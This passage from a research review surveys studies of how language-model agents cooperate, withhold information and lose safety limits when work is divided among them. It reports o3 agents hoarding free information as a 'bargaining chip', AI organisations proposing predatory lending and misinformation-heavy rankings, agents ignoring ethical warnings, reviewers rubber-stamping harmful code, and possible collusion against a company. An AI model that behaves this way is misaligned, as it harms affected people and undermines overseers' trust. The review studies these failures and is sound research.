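Without a remedy, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With a remedy, the models mostly justified their choices by their own interest, so they seem to have cooperated because it benefited them. The simulation supports this, since selection for high individual scores increased cooperation. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, and a model trained specifically to exploit the remedies might do better.

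Mediators did worse than contracts at first largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The proposed mediators were usually sound, since delegating to them was an equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Contracts were harder to write for the trust game, where most models succeeded in only 50% to 67% of cases.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each remedy except the simpler form of reputation can support cooperation in a strong form of equilibrium, if repeated games are likely enough to continue. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium. They leave non-binding talk before the game off their list of remedies because a player who has promised to cooperate still gains by defecting.

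These games are much simpler than a business process. The players knew all the rules and payoffs, and the software enforced every contract. A shop whose agents see different parts of an order would have to establish what each agent did before it could enforce a contract.

Agents can also cooperate against the process. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion at the expense of others. In the travel-expense process, the traveller could offer the manager a contract for a share of every approved claim. Both would willingly sign it, and the company would lose money.

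## Do language-model agents keep to the shared goal when each holds one part?

The warehouse agent that earns a bonus for every release has an incentive to work against the shop, but language-model agents can also fall short of a shared goal without one. Two studies from April 2026 tested this. In one, agents lost nothing by helping, and all were told to help. The other compared teams with single agents on jobs where the profitable answer was also the harmful one.

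### Free information that agents don't share

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) puts ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company's 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, are spread among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. There is no penalty for sending messages, and an agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

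Every agent is prompted to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. Each finished task earns $10,000, credited to the agent that submits it. Sending a piece therefore helps the group but doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so a selfish agent would have no reason to send or withhold it.

The best joint policy is simple. Each agent asks every holder for every piece it lacks, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it can. Agents can submit a task the round after they request its pieces, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 per game. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more than estimated, because the pieces spread during the game and agents gradually needed to request fewer of them.

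Yadav and colleagues then ran two other versions of the game to separate unwillingness from inability. In one, software sent all the requests, and the agents had to answer them. In the other, software truthfully answered every request, but the agents had to ask for what they needed and submit their tasks. The table shows the average number of tasks finished, as a share of 204, over five games for each model in each version.

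| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

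OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when replies were guaranteed, so it could evidently ask for information and finish tasks. Automatic requests didn't help it at all, which suggests that its problem was how its agents responded to each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, usually answered requests but didn't ask for enough information. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both asking and answering.

A model's general ability correlated only weakly with its result (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. *CollabSim* (2026), which tests agents on four kinds of joint task, also finds that skill at solving tasks doesn't fully account for skill at working together. In one example, a Llama 4 agent directs its partner to a stone wall without checking whether the partner's map shows one.

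Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents from ten to 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of the ceiling fell only from 79% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 did worse, finishing no more tasks with 20 agents than with ten. The paper reports that efficiency collapsed, but its efficiency figures for 20 agents match the share of the ceiling, while those for ten agents measure something else.

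### Unwilling, confused or overloaded

The conference summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes some of the models as unwilling to help. The best evidence for this comes from notes the agents wrote before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

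The evidence is much weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, yet automatic requests cut its result from 50.4% to 17.2%. GPT-5-mini's result also fell, by half. Extra requests give an agent more chances to help and no new reason to refuse, so unwillingness alone doesn't explain these drops.

The version with automatic requests doesn't measure willingness alone, because the agents also made other mistakes. In that version, o3-mini's agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces, compared with 95% in the ordinary game. For o3, the figure was 43%. These failures to submit didn't involve withholding anything from another agent. The requests may have distracted the agents, since the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round.

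Some agents may have misunderstood the game. An o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but it would have kept its copy anyway. The printed prompt describes how to "transfer" information without stating that the sender keeps it, though an agent could discover this by checking its own list after sending something. The prompt also displays every agent's revenue and includes a warning that agents can alter the information they send. A model could easily interpret this as a competition, despite the instruction to cooperate.

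### Instructions, bonuses and hidden progress

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the ordinary game. The first explicitly told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks immediately. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the other agents' revenue, public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. The table again gives results as shares of the 204-task ceiling.

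| Model | Ordinary game | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

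The paper concludes that instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that are uncooperative. The results for o3 fit this, since it gained far more from the bonus, but GPT-5-mini and o3-mini gained more from instructions even though the paper also classes them as uncooperative. If a model starts sharing when told exactly what cooperation involves, it probably had no strong tendency to withhold.

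Hiding progress helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes. But this condition removed three things at once, so the experiment can't show that comparison with other agents caused the trouble. Claude Sonnet 4's apparent loss could be due to chance.

A later study gives clearer evidence that irrelevant information about other agents can harm cooperation. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (September 2026), researchers put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models in cooperative games. When agents could see labels showing which family the others belonged to, they formed factions with agents that shared their label and used 55% more tokens on average to reach a decision. They did the same when the labels were shuffled or arbitrary. The factions disappeared when the researchers removed the labels.

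### Better business, worse behaviour

Free information is an unusually easy case because the right action is the same for every agent. In many jobs, the shared goal also limits how agents may achieve it. For example, a shop wants to fill orders cheaply without sending out lamps with faulty wiring. When a manager divides up such a job, each worker needs to know both the task and its limits.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested what happens to those limits. The researchers, from Anthropic and two research programmes, compared single agents with organisations in which agents had different roles and a common goal. They used 12 tasks:

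- **Ten consulting jobs.** A client asks for a business plan in a situation modelled on a case in which a US regulator penalised a company. One client is a bank that makes unusually large profits from poor and minority borrowers who keep refinancing their loans.
- **A news recommender.** Agents write a program that picks 50 articles to attract as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation. In the data, the false articles tend to get more views.
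- **A sepsis classifier.** Agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They have to limit both missed cases and average cost.

A language model graded each business plan from 1 to 7 on its value to the client and, separately, on how well it followed the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The researchers measured the two programs' results directly by running them on new data. They designed all the tasks to create a tension between profit and good behaviour, so the results don't show how often organisations misbehave in ordinary work.

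With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations of agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on behaviour. In the bank example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. It scored 2 for business and 7 for behaviour. An organisation proposed targeting postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for behaviour.

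Across the consulting jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for behaviour than organisations did. They also refused more often, and refusals usually got top marks for behaviour. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals account for only about a fifth of the original gap. On one job, a plan to expand a social media service, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

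A grader might reward cautious wording rather than good plans. To check this, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the plans by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters didn't know which plans came from organisations. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave plans from organisations an average of 0.38 and plans from single agents 0.72, compared with the model's averages of 0.42 and 0.85 for the same plans. The gap in the human ratings was also large, but somewhat smaller than the model's. The raters weren't ethicists. Only one person rated each plan, so the study can't show how closely different people would agree.

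### How the limits get lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two mechanisms. The first is that limits disappear when a manager divides up the work. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches only did their part. Single agents, which saw the whole problem, always considered its ethics.

In one news recommender, the parts written by different agents contradicted each other. One agent wrote documentation stating that the system should minimise misinformation. Another wrote ranking code that scored each article by its likelihood of being misinformation (weighted 70%) and the confidence of that estimate (30%), then put the highest scores first. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program.

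That formula would make sense in a program that sends suspicious articles to a fact-checker, so the agent may have misunderstood what its part was for rather than decided to pursue views at any cost. Shen and colleagues write that neither agent could see the other's work. But the coding agents shared a codebase, so either could probably have opened the other's file. If so, they had access to the information but no instruction that led them to look for it.

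The second mechanism is that warnings don't change the result. Consulting agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Others added caveats to a harmful proposal but left it in place. Facts can also disappear or weaken at a handoff, but here the recipients had the complete warning.

Reviewers also often failed to stop harmful work. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent that had written the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the request without mentioning the difference. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved work that passed. Each agent could leave the safety of the whole system to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders who fail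 to help in emergencies when others are present.

### Did newer models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much worse organisations did than single agents on behaviour, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis classifier | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

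The gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in two settings, as did the organisations' advantage on business goals. In the third setting, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap remained. Even in consulting, a few organisations still produced plans with very low behaviour scores.

The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap between single agents and organisations. GPT-4.1 scored low whether it worked alone or in an organisation. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations did worse than single agents on business goals. Because OpenAI doesn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

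*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested five Claude models on the two software tasks. It compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did on safety, measured as the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

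| Model | Sepsis classifier | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. The improvement that Shen and colleagues saw with Opus 4.5 on the sepsis task evidently didn't carry over to all later models, although the two studies organised their teams differently. On the consulting jobs, Srinivasan and colleagues again found a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the other models.

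Neither teams nor single agents could meet both targets in the sepsis task, so they had to compromise. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so a program must treat at least 27 people to meet the first target. Even if it discharges everyone else, the average is $1,445. The teams chose a cheaper and more dangerous compromise, or ended up with one because no agent examined the whole program.

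### Nobody's job

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts to find out which of these had happened. The model recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though any of their nine agents could have done so. Some agents noticed the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it for someone else to fix.

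Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of that gap. This doesn't prove that those differences caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control which teams ran tests. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each program's performance, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

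These behaviours accounted for much less of the gap in the news recommender task, only 16%. Teams of Mythos Preview agents never noticed any harm in that task, yet their programs were nearly as safe as those of single agents. A team can evidently produce a fairly safe program without anyone checking it, if the separate parts happen to be cautious.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap in either task, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer can create a new problem if other agents rely on its judgment. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (May 2026) tested how models behave when told about simulated colleagues. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell as low as 23% on a set of programming problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 59% on two other sets. Accuracy was usually lowest with two colleagues and recovered somewhat in larger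 groups. The Claude model in the study was unaffected.

That result does not necessarily contradict the large gaps in Claude teams, because the two studies tested different things. An agent may resist other agents' opinions about its own answer and still do nothing about a fault in another agent's part. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that freely rewrote other agents' work would cause other problems.

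### A conflicting goal or a forgotten one?

None of the agents in these studies was rewarded for withholding information or recommending false news. They may have pursued goals of their own anyway, or they may simply have lost track of the shared goal.

Whether the agents kept to the shared goal in the consulting jobs depends partly on what that goal includes. The clients asked for profit, and the organisations met that request better than single agents did. They failed only if the shared goal also includes the model developer's rules, which most companies would probably want followed but these clients hadn't mentioned. The software tasks are clearer cases because their instructions stated both the business target and the safety target.

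The comparison with single agents is evidence against a deep conflict. The same model behaved better when it had the whole job, so the worse behavior came from dividing the job rather than from a general preference for profit over safety. An agent told only to write a ranking function has an individual goal that omits part of the process-level goal, as does an agent that earns a bonus for each release. But the first agent may have no stake in its narrower goal and may drop it as soon as someone explains the wider one.

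Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager write a statement of the system's safety requirements and give it to every programmer, which is close to reminding each agent of the shared goal. On the sepsis task, this recovered about 90% of the gap for Mythos Preview but only about a fifth for Opus 4.6, for which knowing the goal was clearly not enough. The statement didn't make teams more likely to test the program or notice the harm, and the researchers think it worked by making each agent more cautious about its own part. Appointing one agent to take charge of safety recovered the whole gap for Opus 4.6, which suggests that its agents had been treating safety as someone else's job.

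Yadav and colleagues' agents could all see the shared goal in every prompt, so they can't have lost it through delegation. For o3, the bonus for sharing worked better than explicit instructions, as one would expect if it pursued its own revenue. But an agent can also infer from the bonus that the designer wants it to share. A better test would pay agents a small bonus for *not* sharing, while telling them to maximise the group's revenue. Agents would keep sharing if they pursued the group's goal and stop if they pursued their own revenue.

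*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) comes close to that test. In its game, players give up some money to help a group reach a target and avoid a collective loss. The experimenters paired language models with scripted partners whose behaviour meant that any contribution lost the model money. A player concerned only with its own payoff would have contributed nothing, but every model contributed. Two continued even after their money could no longer affect the outcome. The paper suggests that a prompt with a group target and a fixed number of rounds may lead models to pay an equal share each round. An agent that does this looks cooperative in most games, even though it isn't following its own interest or the group's.

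## Which arrangements of agents reduce coordination failure?

An organization that uses AI agents usually can't retrain them, but it can decide how many to use, which ones exchange messages, and what they can all read. The broadest choice is between a single agent, an orchestrator with workers, and a group of peers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these options on six sets of tasks. The current version, revised in 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Its nine models are GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The tools and task prompts were the same in every arrangement:

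- **Single agent.** One agent does the whole task.
- **Independent agents.** Three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Orchestrator.** One agent divides the task among three workers, reads their results and can send them back for up to five rounds.
- **Peers.** Three agents discuss the task with each other for three rounds.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message each other.

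The table shows average success rates for the first four arrangements on five of the task sets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

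In the sixth set, which involved command-line work, an orchestrator reduced success from 34% to 28%. Averaged over all six sets and all four kinds of team, adding agents made almost no difference (−0.3%), but individual results included very large gains and losses.

Records of the runs suggest that dividing a task among agents works better when its parts can be done independently. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different workers, although everyone could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, one worker could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations, all without waiting for each other. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

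This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results. Their complexity score for each task set isn't an independent test of it, because the score already depends on how much teams lost on those tasks.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Results on crafting and software repair fit the rule, but on office tasks peer agents did slightly better than a single agent, which already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical support is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When Kim and colleagues accounted for results within a task set being similar, the effect that represents the rule in their model could have been due to chance. The effect that held up shows only that tasks on which a single agent does well tend to go well in general.

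Three newer models scored higher on web research in their best team than alone. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These comparisons favour teams a little, because each uses the best of four team results, chosen after the fact. For all three, the statistical model wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best.

### What coordination costs

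A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one step of reasoning and its response. Independent agents took 11.4 turns in total, peers 26.1, an orchestrator's team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues express these increases as overheads of 58%, 263%, 285% and 515%. They describe overhead at one point as a count of messages, but it must measure extra turns, because independent agents send each other no messages and still have an overhead of 58%.

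Peers, an orchestrator's team and a hybrid each sent about 11 messages per task, based on multiplying the number of turns by the reported messages per turn. The hybrid took more turns but evidently didn't communicate more.

The study's claim to have given every arrangement the same resources is doubtful. An orchestrator's team had nearly the same average success rate as a single agent but less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. The appendix also limits a single agent to 10 steps, while three workers with three steps each in up to five rounds could take 45 in total. If teams did have more resources, their failure to do better on average is more striking, but some of their gain in financial analysis may come from doing more work rather than from dividing the work.

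The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. By Kim and colleagues' fitted formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four leaves each agent too little for reasoning. In their test of larger teams, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

### What error amplification measures

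Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because the paper defines two different factors.

The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's:

A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

Based on the paper's average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so the independent agents' failure rate was about 1.18 times that of single agents. For a team with an orchestrator, the failure rate was about 1.01 times that of single agents.

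The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate, from the text of each run's records, how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. On this measure, a single agent is set at 1, hybrids score 5.1 and peers score 7.8. The 17.2 for independent agents doesn't mean that they failed 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails more than half.

Even as a measure of extra work, the factor is hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest value, yet they don't coordinate at all, and the same study records no coordination failures for them. The factor also has no significant effect of its own on success once the statistical model includes the other measurements.

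A breakdown of errors by type is more useful for deciding whether to appoint an orchestrator.

| Error | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory claims | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistakes that build up in calculations | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
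| Misread messages or clashing assignments | none | none | 1.8% | 3.2% |

An orchestrator is best at catching errors that it can find by comparing reports. If the lamp shop's stock agent reports no lamps left and its delivery agent reports one packed, the orchestrator can tell that one of them is wrong. A slightly wrong total looks as plausible as the right one, so the orchestrator has to redo the calculation from the original numbers to find the mistake.

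The orchestrator cannot detect some errors. If the stock agent doesn't report the scratch on the last lamp, comparing the reports will not reveal it. Workers that run on the same model may all make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. The orchestrator can also cause coordination failure by dividing a task that one agent should have done, as in the crafting example.

Fewer errors of these kinds didn't lead teams with an orchestrator to finish more tasks than single agents. The teams averaged 46.3% and single agents 46.6%. The orchestrator mostly made up for losses from splitting the work.

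### Finding a time to meet

The scaling study kept its arrangements fixed, while *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents write down and the form in which they talk. In one of its tasks, five agents must find a 20-minute meeting slot within five days. Each sees only its own calendar and may not disclose all of it. Between two and five slots suit everyone, and the group succeeds only if it settles on one of them.

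In the basic version, the agents take turns writing to a group chat. A second version adds structured memory, which gives each agent a list of its free periods instead of its busy ones and keeps a shared record of the slots the group has proposed and rejected. A third version adds a fixed procedure. The table shows the share of 200 meetings that the agents scheduled successfully.

| Model | Group chat | With memory | With memory and procedure |
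|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The procedure works like this:

1. **Scan.** Each agent adds up its free time in every morning, afternoon and evening, ignoring any block without 20 free minutes in a row. It reports its best three blocks.
2. **Narrow down.** A coordinator that can't see the calendars counts the reports and picks the two most popular blocks.
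3. **Propose.** Each agent suggests a few exact slots within those blocks, preferring times that nobody else has covered.
4. **Clean up.** The coordinator removes duplicates, slots of the wrong length and slots the group has already rejected, then numbers the rest.
5. **Vote.** Each agent checks every numbered slot against its own free periods and answers 1 or 0.
6. **Decide.** The coordinator adds up the votes. A slot with five votes wins. If there is none, all the slots go on the rejected list and the agents propose new ones.

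Scanning, proposing and voting take one round each, so a limit of five rounds leaves time for a second set of proposals and a second vote.

In one set of calendars, everyone was free on day 4 from 8:00 to 8:20, but the agents chose that slot only when they used the full procedure. In the group chat, two agents kept proposing an afternoon slot on day 3 that a third agent couldn't make. With memory, the right slot stayed on the list and four agents voted yes. The fifth repeated the day and time, which the coordinator didn't count as a vote, and the group ran out of rounds. With the full procedure, the slot was one of 15 candidates, received five votes and won in the third round.

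All the information needed was there in the second attempt. What the group lacked was an agreed way to say yes.

Memory consists of the negotiation history and a list of free periods. Chu and colleagues tested the history alone, leaving calendars in their original form. The history raised Qwen-Plus's success rate from 13.5% to 39.5%, and adding the list made almost no further difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the history raised success from 17% to 27%, and the list accounted for the rest of the improvement.

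The procedure doesn't always make agents send more text. Gemini's agents sent about as much with it as in the group chat and roughly half as much as with memory alone, but GPT-5-nano's messages grew from 1,116 tokens to 2,942. These counts exclude private reasoning and the text each agent has to read.

More than a third of meetings still failed. The scan may be one reason, because the blocks with the most free time don't necessarily contain a slot that suits all five agents. Ordinary software could easily avoid many of the remaining mistakes, since the experiment used language models to check slots against calendars and add up five votes, which a program can do without error. A trusted program with access to all five calendars would find every possible slot at once. The task is difficult only because the calendars are kept private, and the procedure doesn't keep them fully private, since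 each agent in the example revealed whether it was free at 15 times.

In another of the study's tasks, which lasts 50 rounds, agents that see only their surroundings collect wood, sand and stone on a grid and carry them to warehouses. DeepSeek-V3.2's score, relative to a plan made with the complete map, rose from 18.6% to 50.1% when agents could remember what they had seen. Letting each agent choose when to send a message, and to whom, raised it to 59.0%. A fixed message format added only one more point but made messages shorter. Memory therefore helped this model far more than messages did, though the two helped GPT-5-nano equally.

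Received messages can also mislead an agent. One agent at a warehouse saw that there was no room left for sand, but a teammate had written earlier that there was. The agent blamed the difference on "a sync lag", trusted the message, and tried unsuccessfully to unload its sand. Messages about things that change need a timestamp, and agents need a rule for conflicting reports, which should normally be to trust their own newer observations over older messages.

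### Does an orchestrator tell each worker what it needs?

Workers under an orchestrator usually start with whatever information it puts in their instructions. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models write those instructions well. Each of its 110 scenarios describes two to six roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, and gives 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give every role exactly the pieces it needs. In one version of the test, the model lists each role's pieces by number, and in the other it writes the actual instructions. Each scenario includes a decoy, such as a tip on formatting prompts, which is useful to the model as it writes but not to any worker.

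On average, the 33 models got all the roles in a scenario right only 17.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by two GPT-5.6 models with 42.7% and 35.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 32.0%, Claude Fable 5 31.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.8%. Newer models did not always do better. The test predates the models released in the autumn of 2026.

The score is strict because a single misplaced piece in any role counts as failure. If a scenario had four roles and a model's mistakes in them were independent, the model would score 17.2% by getting each role right about 64% of the time.

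When listing pieces by number, models gave workers an average of 2.2 unnecessary pieces per scenario. They also left out background that several roles shared, so 17% to 45% of reviewers didn't receive it, depending on the scenario's structure. A reviewer who doesn't know the purpose of the work can still check whether a program runs, but not whether it does what the customer wanted.

Many unnecessary pieces are harmless, but an orchestrator that shows the programmer the reviewer's private tests lets the programmer write code that passes those tests and does nothing else. Other models confused which agent should write the plan and which should write the solution. Some put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the worker would see the instruction only when it was already reading the file.

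The study has two main weaknesses. Sun and colleagues decided what each role needs themselves and didn't measure whether outsiders would agree. They also graded the instructions without giving them to any workers, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes would have spoiled the result. Some might not have, because real workers can sometimes ask for what they lack or find it in a shared file.

### Letting software keep the record

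A language model acting as orchestrator has to keep track of the state of the process, decide what comes next and give each participant the information it needs. Ordinary workflow software has done the first two jobs for decades, and it doesn't lose track of steps. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes CUGA FLO, an IBM system that leaves those two jobs to workflow software and calls in agents only at certain points.

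The workflow engine holds the diagram of the process and carries it out step by step. When it reaches a task that needs judgment, it pauses and sends an agent the task, the diagram, and the current state and history of the process. The agent returns its result, and the engine records it and moves on. The agents never message each other, so everything one agent learns from another passes through this record.

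At the lamp shop, the engine would call the stock agent first and wait. The payment agent wouldn't start until the record showed a reservation, so it couldn't charge the card too early. The delivery agent would then read the same record, including any change of address that an earlier step had saved.

Agents also help decide which steps the process follows. At a branch, a tool first uses recorded values to check a condition, such as whether the loan is above a limit, and then an agent chooses the path. At marked points between steps, another agent can recommend skipping a task, adding one, swapping two or ending the process. The engine makes the change only if a separate list of permissions allows it. The list works even when the agent reasons badly, because it doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions.

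The permission list can keep a process running when it should stop, because the system replaces a forbidden recommendation with a supposedly safe default, such as continuing. For example, if the agent notices signs of fraud and recommends ending the process, but the list doesn't allow that, the process would continue. Stopping and calling a person would be a better default for payments and other steps that are hard to undo.

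Fournier and Limonad demonstrate the system on a loan application but don't compare its results with another arrangement. Its design should prevent agents from working in the wrong order, losing handoffs, or disagreeing about how far the process has got. It can't verify that an entry is true or complete. A stock agent can leave a lamp's scratch out of a database as easily as out of a message. But if a designer requires a field for the lamp's condition, the agent has to report the scratch or write something false, which is easier to detect than an omission.

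Sending every agent the full state and history also removes some of the protection that partial views provide. For example, a delivery agent needs to know that the customer has paid but does not need the customer's credit history.

### Choosing an arrangement

Merging roles removes the handoff. In the order example, one agent that sees both the stock and the payment earns 6.4 per order without sending a message, compared with 5.12 for two agents that can't communicate. A single agent is the sensible starting point when steps depend closely on each other and fit into one context window. The two programming agents that had to add options to the same few lines of code are good candidates for merging.

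Merging all the steps into one agent gives it all the access rights, so nothing limits the damage if it goes wrong. A single agent also can't work on several things at once, and a long task may involve more information than it can use reliably. A company can instead merge only the steps that share many details and keep a handoff where just one or two facts have to pass between agents, such as confirmation of payment and the delivery address.

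An orchestrator makes sense when the parts are mostly independent and an agent has to combine them, as in the financial analyses. When decisions are closely connected, sharing facts through an orchestrator takes more messages than sharing them directly. If both agents in the order example report to an orchestrator and wait for its instructions, each order takes four messages and the average reward is 6.4 − 4c, where c is the reward deducted per message. Two peers that warn each other only of bad news average 6.4 − 0.4c.

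The orchestrator is also a single point of failure. If the two agents hold whenever it is unavailable, an outage on more than 20% of orders would bring the shop's average below the 5.12 it would get without an orchestrator, even with free messages. Letting the agents fall back on their own signals would help, but only if both notice the outage. A large team can also overwhelm the orchestrator, because every report passes through its one context window. This may have happened to the hubs in the teams that sorted divided data.

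A shared record suits facts that change and that several agents act on, such as what is in stock, who is working on which file, what the team has agreed, and which meeting slots have been rejected. Agents can read the record instead of asking each other, and a new agent can use it to catch up. But the record has to let an agent check and claim something in one step. Otherwise, two agents can both read that the last lamp is free before either reserves it, and then both reserve it.

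A shared record can fail or fill up with errors like any other central component, and one wrong entry misleads every agent that reads it. False entries are a bigger worry than outages because companies know how to keep copies of a database. To protect privacy, the company can set fixed access rights for each field. This is safer than relying on an orchestrator's judgment, given how often models passed information to the wrong role.

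Checks are worth adding where a mistake is expensive and a check can find it with evidence of its own, such as a test of the combined program or a look at the shelf. But they can also cost more than they save. Suppose the two agents in the order example act on their own signals, and a checker reviews each order before anything happens. It stops a share d of the orders in which only one agent would have acted, wrongly stops a share w of the good orders, and costs k per order. Its value is:

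1.28d − 6.4w − k

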